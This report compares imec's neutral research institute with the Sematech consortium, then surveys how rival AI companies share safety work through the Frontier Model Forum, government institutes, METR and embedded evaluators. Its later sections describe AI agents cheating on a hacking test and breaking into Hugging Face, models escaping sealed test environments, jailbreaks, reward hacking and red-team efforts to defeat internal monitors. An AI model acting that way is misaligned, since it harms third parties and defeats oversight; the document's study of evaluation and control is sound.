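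Governments can change the limits on defence work. Flanders has had a directive on public support for research with possible military uses since 1994, and politicians, companies and peace groups have argued ever since over whether to tighten or relax it (Vlaams Vredesinstituut, *De IWT-richtlijn m.b.t. steun aan onderzoeksprojecten met een mogelijke militaire affiniteit*, 2019). An advisory committee now uses six criteria, including ethics, foreign policy and arms exports, to judge the subsidy applications referred to it (VLAIO, *Criteria voor het Ethisch en Strategisch Advies Comité (ESAC)*, 2026). It is unclear whether imec's annual grant has to pass a similar test.

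Limits on military research can change quickly. KU Leuven and the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, which both have academics on imec's board, have adopted frameworks that allow more military and dual-use research (Belga News Agency, *Flemish universities loosen restrictions on military research*). An institute that wants a firmer limit could write it into its statutes and allow changes only with the consent of members who do not depend on the defence ministry. If it does accept military work, putting that work in a separate company with its own staff and rooms would make it easier to keep secrecy rules out of the shared programs.

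A host country without a national champion is still worth looking for, especially if the partners already distrust one another's governments. But the founders should also decide which countries' companies they want to serve, and consider what would happen if the host's closest ally objected to one of them. Each contract should state whether a partner shut out by law gets back its unused fees and the machines it lent, and which results it may keep using, because these terms are much easier to agree on before anyone knows which partner will be excluded.

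## How a neutral institute compares with a members' consortium

The best-known alternative to imec's model is Sematech, a consortium that leading American chipmakers founded in 1987 and governed themselves. Japanese chipmakers were taking market share from them at the time, and the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, warned in a report that this could threaten national security. Sematech therefore began as an effort to rescue a national industry, whereas imec had hardly any chip industry at home.

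Imec and Sematech were alike in some ways. Irwin and Klenow (1996), in *High-tech R&D subsidies*, note that Sematech's by-laws barred it from selling chips, and that it did not design them or limit its members' independent research. The two differed in who was in charge and how much a company had to accept to join.

### How Sematech worked

Sematech had 13 charter members in 1987 and 14 members a year later, according to Flamm and Wang's *SEMATECH Revisited* (2003). Some, such as Intel, AMD and Texas Instruments, mainly made chips. Others, such as IBM, Hewlett-Packard and AT&T, also built systems that used chips. William Spencer, Sematech's former head, recalled in a National Academies volume that the members together represented about 75 percent of the American chip industry. Only American-owned companies could join, and Sematech turned down a Japanese applicant in 1988. Flamm and Wang identify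 the applicant as NEC, but Irwin and Klenow identify it as Hitachi's American subsidiary.

Each member paid 1 percent of its chip revenue, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million. A company with chip sales of $50 million therefore paid 2 percent, and one with sales of $3 billion paid 0.5 percent. Smaller firms such as Cypress Semiconductor complained that they could not afford the dues or spare their best engineers for a year or more.

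The Defense Department matched the members' money with up to $100 million a year, which gave Sematech a budget of about $200 million. The department's research agency, DARPA, monitored the public share. But the member companies planned and oversaw the research themselves, according to *Federal Research* (1992), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. Suppliers of machines and materials formed their own organisation, SEMI/SEMATECH, which had one seat on Sematech's board.

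About 220 of the consortium's roughly 400 technical staff in Austin, Texas, were assignees, or about 55 percent. Assignees were employees whom the members posted there for 6 to 30 months. GAO put their share at about 60 percent in 1992. In imec's 3D program, the partners' residents made up 24 percent of the team.

Sematech's rules for sharing results at first favoured its paying members. They had exclusive use of its knowledge for two years, after which other American firms could license it for a nominal royalty. An equipment maker that developed a machine with Sematech's help could not sell it to non-members for a year. Non-members and equipment makers attacked this "holdback" because it stopped suppliers from selling to some of their own customers. Sematech suspended it in late 1991 and also dropped the two-year rule. Members kept a right of first acceptance, which still got them new machines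 six to nine months before anyone else.

### From joint process research to grants for suppliers

At first, Sematech bought machines, installed them on its own fabrication line and experimented with them. One early aim was to reduce the width of circuit lines in steps from 0.80 to 0.25 microns and pass the methods on to the members. Sematech soon shifted its spending toward projects with equipment makers. Spending on machines for its own line fell from $119 million in 1989 to $45 million in 1990, while projects with equipment makers grew from less than $30 million in 1989 to about $130 million of a $233 million budget in 1991.

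*SEMATECH and collaborative research* (Grindley, Mowery and Silverman, 1994) attributes the change to the difficulty of the original aim, developing the next generation of manufacturing technology. Competition among the members was probably another reason. A new process is close to what chipmakers compete on, and each member already had its own process, but they all needed better machines and stood to suffer if American equipment makers failed.

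Three members left Sematech over the change of direction. LSI Logic and Micron announced their withdrawal in January 1992, and Harris followed a year later. All three complained that Sematech had shifted from developing processes towards giving cash grants to equipment companies.

Federal funding for Sematech ended in fiscal 1996 by mutual agreement. Its members then paid more than before, and it began to admit foreign companies, first to a project on 300-millimetre wafers and then to the whole organisation. By the early 2000s it had eight American and five foreign members. It later moved to Albany, New York. Intel and Samsung left around 2015, and the State University of New York absorbed what remained.

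### The two forms, choice by choice

The table compares imec with Sematech as it was in its first years. Other consortia could choose differently on several of these points.

| Choice | Imec | Sematech |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the agenda | Imec proposes a program, which runs if enough companies pay for it | The members, by consensus, for everyone |
| How a company enters | One program at a time, or several as a core partner | It joins the whole consortium |
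| Who contracts with whom | Each company with imec, on terms the others do not see | All members accept common by-laws and one formula for dues |
| Who holds the results | Mostly imec, sometimes together with a partner | Sematech, which licenses them |
| Who may use them | Partners, as far as each contract allows | All members |
| How a company leaves | It does not renew its contract | It gives two years' notice |
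| Who carries the cost of an exit | Imec first, then perhaps the remaining partners | The leaver for two years, then the remaining members and possibly the government |

Leten and colleagues contrast imec's separate contracts, which let it start programs quickly, with Sematech's slow search for consensus. But to start quickly, imec has to guess what companies will want and pay for the preparation with its own money, while a consortium can ask its members before it spends anything.

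Wessner and Howell call membership of Sematech an all-or-nothing commitment. Micron, one of the three members that left, objected to one use of its dues but could not withhold that part and remain a member. At imec, it could have skipped the program it disliked and stayed in the others.

Because Sematech's members were all under the same rules, a member that knew a rival's chip sales could estimate what the rival paid, and it knew that the rival had no wider rights than its own. Imec's partners have to take both points on trust. But Sematech's sales-based fees did not depend on how useful the research was to each company, so a firm that got little from it paid at the same rate as one that got a great deal.

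If a member left Sematech, the consortium could lose federal money as well as the member's contribution. Suppose a member that paid the maximum of $15 million had left while the government was matching members' contributions dollar for dollar. The members' share would have fallen from $100 million to $85 million. Unless someone made up the difference, the federal share could have fallen by the same amount, reducing the budget from $200 million to $170 million. The two-year notice period gave the other members time to prepare. Imec's contracts presumably also run for a fixed time, but it has not published how long.

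The choice is less clear for suppliers. Sematech paid them for development work and gave them one seat on the board alongside their customers, but for a time it restricted whom they could sell to. Imec gives them no board seat but lets them negotiate limits on who sees how their machines perform. An equipment maker might well prefer Sematech's terms if it is short of money, but would prefer imec's if it has a secret to protect.

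In *How Do Consortia Organize Collaborative R&D?*, Majewski (2004) studied contracts that American companies had registered under a 1984 law on joint research. She found that participants were more likely to outsource their joint research when they competed directly in existing markets. She explains that many consortia organise themselves to keep members from leaking knowledge to one another. This fits the case for imec, but it also shows that companies can combine the two forms by governing a consortium themselves and paying an outside laboratory to do the research.

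### What a consortium does better

A consortium can commit its members to research that each would prefer someone else to pay for. Economists express this problem with a spillover coefficient, β, which runs from 0 to 1. If β is 0.4, every dollar one company spends on research also gives its rival the equivalent of 40 cents of research. The higher β is, the more tempting it is to wait for the rival to spend.

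Flamm and Wang summarise models in which companies do all their research in a joint laboratory and all receive the results. If the companies agree on how much each will pay, the industry gets more useful research than under any other arrangement in the models. It gets the least if each company decides alone, because each hopes to benefit from research the others pay for.

Sematech's fixed dues and long notice period brought it closer to the first case. Imec lies in between, since a company can decline to pay for a program but then gets no licence to the results. That removes much of the temptation to wait, but companies outside a program can still read its papers and buy the better machines that come out of it. Imec's form therefore works best for research that it can keep from those who do not pay, while a consortium suits research whose results will reach everyone anyway better. The models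 are only a rough guide, as Flamm and Wang stress, because they assume that every company in the industry joins.

Members of a consortium may also adopt its results faster. More than half of Sematech's technical staff came from the member companies and later returned to them. Executives told Congress's auditors in 1991 that Sematech's technology spread most easily through contact between people, and that they had begun to buy more American equipment because of Sematech. Imec's residents also take what they learn back to their companies. TSMC sent a researcher to Leuven in 2006 to work on the first EUV machine there, and later ordered a development machine from ASML for delivery in 2013. But consortium members help choose the research and supply a larger share of the staff, so they probably have more people at home waiting for the results.

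Imec can arrange for a single company to adopt its technology. Around 2010, TSMC faced a deadlock because it could not safely develop certain specialised processes without demand, and customers would not design chips for a process that did not exist. Imec and TSMC agreed that imec would show that the new technologies worked and TSMC would then expand production. Such an agreement helps the company that signs it, whereas Sematech's members all had the same claim on its results.

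A consortium's greatest advantage may be its authority to set common standards. *The Structuring of Shared Voluntary Standards in the US Semiconductor Industry* (Browning and Beyer, 1998), a qualitative study, found that such standards were an important outcome of the members' efforts at Sematech. When companies with three-quarters of an industry agree on how to test a machine, suppliers have little choice but to test it that way. Imec can develop and recommend a good test, but no partner has promised to use it.

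Cooperation of this kind formed slowly at Sematech. Browning, Beyer and Shetler (1995) traced its development through interviews, documents and observation. They describe an early period of disorder, after which people and companies began to contribute to the industry without expecting an immediate return, and new routines then sustained the habit. They call the result a "moral community". Because they studied only one consortium, and it survived its early years, their findings do not show how often such a community fails to form. The shared threat from Japan probably helped, and a consortium cannot create such a threat through its by-laws.

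Control by members can also push a laboratory toward shorter-term research. MCC, an American computer research consortium, was founded in 1982 to do long-term research, but its member companies wanted quicker commercial returns, according to the National Academies' *The Government Role in Civilian Technology* (1992). Imec's partners also want quicker returns, which is one reason its unrestricted Flemish funding matters.

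### What the studies of Sematech measured

Irwin and Klenow tried to find out whether Sematech raised or lowered its members' research spending. Spending should have risen, by at most 1 percent of sales, if Sematech committed members to work they would otherwise have left to others, and fallen if it saved them from all doing the same experiments.

They used the published accounts of 71 American companies from 1970 to 1993. The raw averages, as a share of sales, were as follows:

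| Research spending as a share of sales | Before 1988 | From 1988 |
|---|---|---|
| Sematech members | 10.5% | 11.4% |
| Other companies | 7.4% | 11.3% |

Members' research spending rose, but other companies' rose much more. Part of that gap arose because new companies had entered the sample, and these often spend heavily on research before they sell much. Irwin and Klenow therefore compared each company with its own past, allowing for its age, the year and its research spending the year before. They found that membership lowered research spending by 1.0 to 1.8 percent of sales. At 1.4 percent, the reduction came to about $300 million in 1991, or 9 percent of the research spending in their sample. This reduction counts members' payments to Sematech as spending, so members saved more on their own research than they paid in dues.

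Their model also gives an idea of why joining paid. Let θ be the amount of its own research that a member can drop for each dollar that Sematech spends. With 14 equal members, dues of 1 percent of sales and a government that doubles the money, Sematech spends the equivalent of 28 percent of one member's sales. A member's total research spending, including dues, then falls by

**28θ − 1 percent of sales**

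A fall of 1.4 percent implies a θ of about 0.09. Each dollar spent in Austin thus replaced only about 9 cents of research at any one company, but about $1.20 across all 14. Without the government's half of the funding, the saving would have been 14θ − 1, or about 0.2 percent of sales. On these figures, membership would still have been just worth its price, which fits the members' decision to go on paying after 1996. However, this calculation is only as reliable as the estimate of the 1.4 percent fall.

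That estimate has several weaknesses, some of which Irwin and Klenow point out. Companies chose whether to join, so members may have differed from the rest in ways that also affected their spending. Comparing each company with its own past removes lasting differences, but not a change that coincided with joining. The sample left out 8 of the 14 members because chips were not their main business, and it had only 32 yearly observations of members from 1988 on.

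Those missing members may have gained the most. Flamm and Wang describe an unpublished study by Horrigan (1996), who measured how share prices moved when Sematech announced technical results. The announcements strongly helped the shares of companies that both made and used chips, such as IBM and Hewlett-Packard, but did little for the shares of companies that mainly made them, such as Intel and AMD. Irwin and Klenow's sample left out nearly all of the first group. Horrigan also found some sign that non-members benefited. If they did, comparing members with non-members understates how much Sematech helped the industry.

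Flamm and Wang then obtained some of the original data and could not reproduce many of the published results. The headings on two sets of estimates had been swapped, and one published effect of −1.04 should have been about −0.01. The estimate that gives large companies more weight stayed at about −1.5, so any saving may have been mainly at those companies. When they added 46 companies and extended the period to 1998, the estimated effect on research spending ranged from a rise of 1.2 percent of sales to a fall of 6.5 percent, depending on the companies and the method. They concluded, with strong reservations about their own numbers, that Sematech seemed to have reduced its members' research spending somewhat.

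They also objected to the idea that less spending proves less duplication. Suppose two companies each need to spend $60 million on preliminary research before a $30 million project of their own, which would bring in $80 million. Neither would start alone, because each would spend $90 million in all. If they split the cost of the preliminary work, each spends $30 million on it and $60 million in all, so both go ahead. Sharing raises the industry's research spending from nothing to $120 million.

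Link, Teece and Finan (1996) asked Sematech's member companies what a sample of projects completed by April 1993 was worth to them. They used the answers to calculate a private rate of return, and did not try to measure the benefit to anyone else. Flamm and Wang call the answers somewhat suspect, because no member had kept consistent records of its benefits. When a company would not guess, Link and his colleagues counted the benefit as zero, so they thought their result was probably too low. But the companies that did answer had chosen to be members, and nobody could observe what they would have earned without Sematech.

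Companies' own claims are larger but are weaker evidence. Intel believed that it had saved $200 million to $300 million in return for about $17 million a year. In a mid-2000s speech recommending Sematech's model to other industries, one of its strategists claimed an annual return to members of 540 percent, as Silicon Semiconductor's *SEMATECH's collaborative model* reported.

The evidence on imec is even more limited. Leten and colleagues describe its rules and count patents and papers, and Wessner and Howell report its income and its effect on the Belgian economy. They do not measure whether partners spend less on research, earn more or bring new processes into production sooner than companies that do not take part. At both institutions, large companies kept paying for years, which is good evidence that they expected a benefit but weak evidence of how large it was.

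A better study of imec is possible because companies join it program by program. A researcher could compare a company's progress in fields where it joined a program with its progress in fields where it did not. This would control for differences between companies, though a company would still tend to join where it had most to gain. The researcher would need to know which companies joined which programs and when, which imec could disclose for older programs without exposing anything its partners still need to keep secret.

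### Does neutrality explain imec's success?

Imec's managers credit its neutrality for its success, and the timing is consistent with that explanation. Samsung and Intel came to a laboratory that had no home chipmaker to favour. But imec also had steady subsidies, an expensive facility, a close relationship with ASML and an early start. Other research centres had some of these advantages without the same neutrality, so comparing them with imec gives a rough test of how much neutrality mattered.

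CEA-Leti in Grenoble is the clearest case of a centre surviving without neutrality. The laboratory dates from 1967 and belongs to the CEA, France's state research body for atomic and alternative energy. It has long worked with the chipmaker STMicroelectronics, which is nearby. Van den hove contrasts imec with centres that have a large company next door, as Leti does, yet Leti is still one of Europe's leading chip laboratories. A public laboratory can evidently last for decades with state support and a strong local partner. Neutrality may therefore explain why so many rivals from different continents use imec, but not why imec still exists.

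Being close to ASML cannot fully explain why TSMC, Samsung and Intel all work at imec, because the Albany NanoTech Complex in New York State also had early access to EUV and did not gain the same position. Albany and imec received ASML's first two EUV machines, and Wessner and Howell write that engineers from ASML and Albany's college of nanotechnology created Albany's machine together. Albany also had an expensive facility and large sums from the state. Its leading industrial partner has long been IBM, which now works there with Rapidus on 2 nm chips, and it has succeeded in attracting other companies too.

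Imec's expensive facility is a better explanation for why partners stay than for why they joined. Van den hove puts the investment in it at more than $5 billion over 40 years, and few companies would want to build another. But joint research with partners paid for much of it, so the facility is partly a result of imec's success. Access to EUV machines is also a weaker explanation for why partners joined, because Intel and Samsung entered the 45 nm programs three years before the first EUV machine reached Leuven, although imec's older work with ASML may already have attracted them.

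Over time, imec has built a growing stock of background IP, which it can offer to each new partner. An early start does not distinguish it from its competitors, since Sematech opened five years before imec began its first IAPs and Leti is much older than either. Sematech had nearly three decades to build a similar stock, but its rules gave members access to all its results and for years made them available to other American firms, which left it with less to hold back for the next program.

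Steady public money is a more plausible explanation for imec's success. Natcast, a non-profit that the US government funded under the CHIPS Act to run a national chip research centre, lost that support early. In October 2024 Wessner and Howell urged it to learn from imec. In August 2025, under a new administration, the Commerce Department declared its agreement with Natcast invalid and took back up to $7.4 billion, arguing that the previous administration had lacked the authority to create the organisation. Natcast had hardly begun its research, so we can't judge from its closure whether rivals would have trusted it. It had one main funder and no industry income to fall back on. Imec was just as dependent on Flanders in 1984, but Flanders kept funding it for the ten years it needed to find other customers.

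Subsidy cannot explain everything either, since Sematech lasted for nearly twenty years after its federal funding ended. Judging from these cases, public money probably kept imec running long enough for neutrality to matter, and the facility and the stock of IP then made it hard to leave. Five institutions in different countries are too few to show how much each factor contributed. *Collaborative R&D*, an essay in *Issues in Science and Technology*, criticizes how little systematic evaluation even American programs have received and argues that a single model is unlikely to suit them all.

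Two of the differences between imec and Sematech also have little to do with who governs. Sematech excluded foreign companies at first because its founders and the Pentagon wanted to help American ones, but it later admitted them while remaining a consortium. A consortium could also let its members pay for some programs and skip others, as imec does. If rivals stayed at imec because they could choose programs, a consortium could offer companies much of the same benefit without their giving up control to a neutral host. Intel, a founder of Sematech, belonged to both Sematech and imec for about a decade, so it evidently did not regard them as substitutes.

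## Which AI safety bodies rival AI companies already share

Rival AI companies already share some safety work through several separate bodies. Six of them formed or joined the Frontier Model Forum, an industry consortium. Two governments test their models through the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). METR, a non-profit research group in California, studies models and safety practices at several of the companies. MLCommons, an engineering consortium of companies and universities, tests different companies' models with the same kinds of questions.

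| Body | Who governs it | Who pays | What it can see | Who may publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Member companies | Members; donors also support its research fund | What members choose to report | The Forum publishes general work; members' warnings go to the other signatories |
| UK AI Security Institute | British government | British taxpayers | Some unreleased models and non-public tools, by voluntary agreement | The institute has published some results |
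| CAISI | US Commerce Department | US taxpayers | Some unreleased models, by voluntary agreement | The institute has published some results |
| METR | Its own board | Donors | Differs by company | METR, within limits agreed with each company |
| MLCommons | Its members | Mainly its members | Models' answers to its questions | MLCommons |

### The companies' own consortium

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023 to reduce the risks of the most advanced models and support industry standards (The Star, *Tech giants form AI group focused on ensuring safety*, 2023). Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, and all six companies are American.

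The Frontier Model Forum does not seem to publish what each member pays. Its founders and some philanthropic partners committed more than $10 million to an AI Safety Fund for independent researchers, according to The Decoder's *AI Safety gets a push from Chris Meserole*. The Fund began its first round of grants in April 2024, and the Forum announced further grantees in December 2025. A grant pays for a researcher's time and computers, but does not by itself give them access to unreleased models.

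In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum agreed to warn one another about dangers specific to advanced AI. The forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists three subjects for these warnings: threats, worrying capabilities (for example in hacking or biological weapons), and weaknesses in models, such as a *jailbreak*, an input that gets a model past its safeguards.

The Frontier Model Forum's mandate included information sharing from the start, but the agreement took 20 months. The members' experts and lawyers spent about a year of that time defining its scope, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The Forum's *Progress Update* reported that the sharing function was in place by February 2026. Sharing is voluntary, however, and members cannot check what others have left out. It is unclear whether members used it to share any warning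 about the runaway AI agents of summer 2026 before the public heard of them.

The Forum's newest project is closer to what Sematech did well, which was to set common standards. In November 2026 it published a draft scale for rating jailbreaks that help with hacking, described in Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*. A jailbreak gets zero to three points on each of four measures:

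- how much it adds to what an attacker could already do
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how easy it is to use
- how easy it is to find

A jailbreak that helps someone knock a website offline might score zero on the first measure, because criminals already sell that service. The baseline rises as ordinary tools improve, so a jailbreak that scores high today may score zero in 2028. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises companies not to rely on the scale in the meantime.

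Three of the members want to form a new body to set standards. OpenAI confirmed in September that it was working on one with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they hope to launch it by early 2027 without government oversight. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). A consortium that needs his consent would probably move slowly on safety standards, which may be one reason the three companies want a smaller one.

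### Governments as hosts

The US institute published its first evaluation in November 2024, when it was still called the US AI Safety Institute. It and its British counterpart tested an updated version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release. FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation by US, UK* reported that the model completed 90 percent of non-expert-level hacking tasks and 36 percent of apprentice-level ones. Jailbreaks also got the model to give answers that its safeguards should have prevented.

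Those scores are long out of date, but the method still matters. The institutes ran the same tests on two OpenAI models for comparison. Imec's low-K program avoided such comparisons, which might have driven suppliers away. A government institute does not depend on the companies' fees, so it can publish a comparison more easily. OpenAI also had little to object to here, since both of its models were already publicly available.

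The British institute has also worked with OpenAI over longer periods. From May 2025 it tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse by attacking them weekly, using tools that OpenAI does not release, according to BrainAI Pro's *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). That account summarises a post by OpenAI, which had an interest in presenting the work as a success.

Britain's position is somewhat like that of Flanders. Its best-known AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, belongs to an American company, so the British government has less reason than the US government to favour one developer over another. But the agreements are voluntary, so the institute needs the companies' goodwill to see a model before release.

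CAISI belongs to the US Commerce Department, which cancelled its agreement with the chip research centre Natcast after a change of government. ETV Bharat reported that people in the industry doubt CAISI has enough money and technical expertise to examine the newest models. Commentators in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* put its funding at $10 million. If that is a yearly budget, it is small compared with what private evaluators now raise.

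### METR between the companies

No AI company owns METR, and METR sells no competing model. It takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, according to METR's *Featured Research*, although Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it model access and tokens, the units used to meter model use. Donors fund the rest of its work. In August 2026 METR reported raising about $71 million in commitments over six months, roughly seven times the initial size of the AI Safety Fund.

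Because METR refuses fees, no company can punish it by withholding payment. A company could still withdraw access, and without access METR cannot study an unreleased model. The free tokens are also a contribution in kind, like the machines that suppliers lend to imec.

METR's role has grown quickly. It began inside another non-profit, the Alignment Research Center, and became independent in December 2023. In an earlier statement, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, it said it had tried some informal tests with companies but had no formal arrangements for access. According to the podcast host Wiblin, by May 2026 OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic were taking part in the same METR study of what newly trained models could get away with inside the companies that built them.

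It has also carried out much the same exercise at two rivals. In March 2026 it reported that one of its employees had spent three weeks trying to defeat some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves. In October it reported a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, done with someone from Redwood Research, another non-profit. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities. A company that tests only its own defences cannot learn first-hand how a competitor's defences fail.

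METR's best-known inquiry dealt with an attack in July 2026. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, while trying to cheat on a test of hacking skills, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* in Tom's Guide. Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood investigated at OpenAI. Their report of 26 August found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack.

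OpenAI gave the investigators only two days on site at first, then invited them back twice, for a total of six days, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had too much material to read, so they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than human researchers'. The report gave the public an account of the attack that did not come from OpenAI alone, but OpenAI decided whether the investigators could come and how long they stayed.

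Anthropic's models similarly got out of test environments that were supposed to be sealed off from the internet and entered outside organisations' systems. METR is investigating that case too, so companies and the public now depend on the same small group for independent accounts of both. ChinaTalk's commentators refer to METR's "monopoly on trust".

Such a group is also a target. In 2026 attackers stole a METR access key for public models and later probed its publicly accessible systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. The more companies confide in METR, the more a thief could gain from a single break-in, a problem imec has had for decades.

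### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", arguing that the AI industry should slow down. He committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to do the same. Later that month OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord that includes a pledge to work with an independent auditor or evaluator, as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reported.

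Two months later, the arrangements at Anthropic and OpenAI looked like this:

| Company | Evaluator | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR, six people | Risks, incidents and company practices | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture; some redactions |
| Anthropic | SecureBio | The chemical and biological chapter of a risk report | Anthropic must approve publication |
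| OpenAI | Apollo Research, six people for four months | Whether models secretly work against their developers | Conversations mainly with approved employees; some redactions |
| OpenAI | METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than METR had proposed |
| OpenAI | Transluce, for six weeks | The quality of OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour | Approved models, documents and researchers only; no publication of results on internal-only models |
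| OpenAI | Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Work mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Reinforcement learning trains a model by having it attempt tasks and rewarding its successes with a score. METR wants to see these training runs because models sometimes learn to earn the score by cheating.

Anthropic's terms for METR are the more generous. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that the company has started to give METR "employee-like access". Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that METR's team has company hardware, office space and access to roughly the same systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can demand redactions in narrow categories but cannot veto a finding, and METR can publicly disagree with a redaction. Reuters had reported earlier that week that both companies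 were seeking significant control over publication, so the evaluators seem to have won concessions.

METR had already been reviewing Anthropic's risk reports for a year. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* marks where its conclusions depend on evidence the public cannot see. But METR did not judge whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out of the report. Readers of such a review have to trust METR's judgement of the evidence and Anthropic's judgement of what to withhold.

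Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reported that Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners regulators place inside large banks, but admits the parallel is imperfect. One large difference is that a bank does not choose its examiners and cannot send them away.

OpenAI announced its four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, their access can include training data, source code, monitoring systems and *checkpoints*, which are copies of a model saved at different stages of training. Apollo's team may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, a right that Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls essential. OpenAI may ask the team to redact confidential material, but may not ask for redactions merely because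 a finding is unfavourable.

This is still much less access than an employee has. Sydney Von Arx of the safety group Nightingale pointed out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program* (2026) that nobody outside OpenAI can read its internal Slack messages, where employees discuss their work. Apollo may publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal.

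The blogger thezvi observes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed called the terms a retreat from Altman's promise. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes its six-week assessment as an initial exercise. The two sides intend to follow it with about eight weeks of broader access in early 2027, and Altman's pledge remains mostly unfulfilled until then.

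Funding is another difficulty. Anthropic holds that an evaluator should own no shares in the company it examines and should not depend on it. Yet Anthropic directly funds the work of the first embedded evaluator it named, the consulting firm Accenture. The two have run a joint business group since December 2025. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for such work. Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic's money, but it has a commercial interest in customers trusting Claude. According to Tom's Guide, other evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess.

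Rivalry between the companies also limits how an evaluator can use what it learns. Anthropic withholds its models' architecture partly because evaluators may also work for competitors. METR's embedded team cannot share its work with METR's other researchers, even those who work with Anthropic on different projects. These restrictions protect Anthropic's secrets, but they also prevent METR from using most of what it learns at Anthropic in its work at OpenAI.

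Imec eases the same conflict with its R1 results, which partners share but outsiders do not get. Embedded evaluators have no such middle category, so a finding either stays inside one company or becomes public. A new way for an agent to escape a test environment would belong in that category, because every developer needs to know about it but publishing the details would help attackers. Forum members could share such a warning under their agreement, but only member companies have signed it, so evaluators depend on one of them to pass the warning on.

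### Tests without a common laboratory

Companies can compare some results without giving outsiders internal access. MLCommons, known for its MLPerf tests of how fast chips run AI programs, also has a benchmark called AILuminate, which tests how chatbots respond to hazardous requests. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), MLCommons administers AILuminate privately and holds some questions in reserve so that it can change the set. A company that knew the questions could train its model to pass without making it any safer.

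Encryption and related methods can hide each side's information from the other. Three Google DeepMind researchers described an arrangement in which "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". They expect this to matter most in tests of hacking ability and tests by governments, where the questions may be secret. In another trial, on a confidential biosecurity benchmark, the secure computation took just over a minute, so time need not be an obstacle, at least for a test of that size.

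This would suit rivals that do not trust one another, because the host would hold fewer secrets. But it works only for questions written in advance. An investigator trying to find out why hundreds of agents attacked a company needs to read records, follow unexpected leads and talk to staff.

OpenAI and Anthropic have also tried sharing without a host. In summer 2025, each ran its own safety tests on the other's publicly available models, with some of the usual safeguards relaxed, and published its findings in August. Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 behaved about as well as its own models or better, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more likely to help with misuse. OpenAI found that Claude models declined to answer up to 70 percent of the questions in a test of factual accuracy, while its own models answered more often and made more mistakes.

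Each company had its models assessed by experts who had no reason to flatter it. But a competitor has a reason to look hardest where its own product is stronger, and neither company had to show the other an unreleased model. Access also depended on commercial relations. Shortly before the results came out, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude over an alleged breach of its terms, though it said safety testing could continue, as Wired reported.

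Exchanges in pairs also become cumbersome as more companies take part. Six companies need 15 agreements for each to test all the others, but only six if they use a common host.

### When rivals depend on the same supplier

Test incidents at Meta and Google in 2026 involved the same contractor, Irregular, which tests the hacking abilities of AI models. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI listed the firm among its outside testers under its former name, Pattern Labs.

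A specialist who works for several companies can spread both good methods and mistakes among them. If a contractor builds similar test environments for three clients, a gap in one may well exist in the others. The clients need to hear about it quickly, but the contractor may be reluctant to tell them if each contract forbids it to discuss the others. Anyone who runs shared test equipment for AI companies should have a duty to tell all of them at once about a fault in it, without naming the company where it appeared.

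Ownership is the other risk. On 3 September 2026 Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, confirmed that it was buying Hugging Face for $12.93 billion and promised to leave it open, according to The Next Web. Developers who use competing chips also distribute their models and data through Hugging Face. Nvidia could favour its own chips there in small ways, such as by making models run on them first, without closing the platform to anyone. It has not said it will, but users who chose an independent platform now have to rely on Nvidia's promise.

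The purchase also affects safety evaluation. Hugging Face is in early discussions with Anthropic about becoming one of its evaluators. Nvidia sells chips to AI companies, and in November 2025 it agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic. Nvidia's ownership of Hugging Face would be hard to reconcile with Anthropic's rule that evaluators not hold shares in the company they examine.

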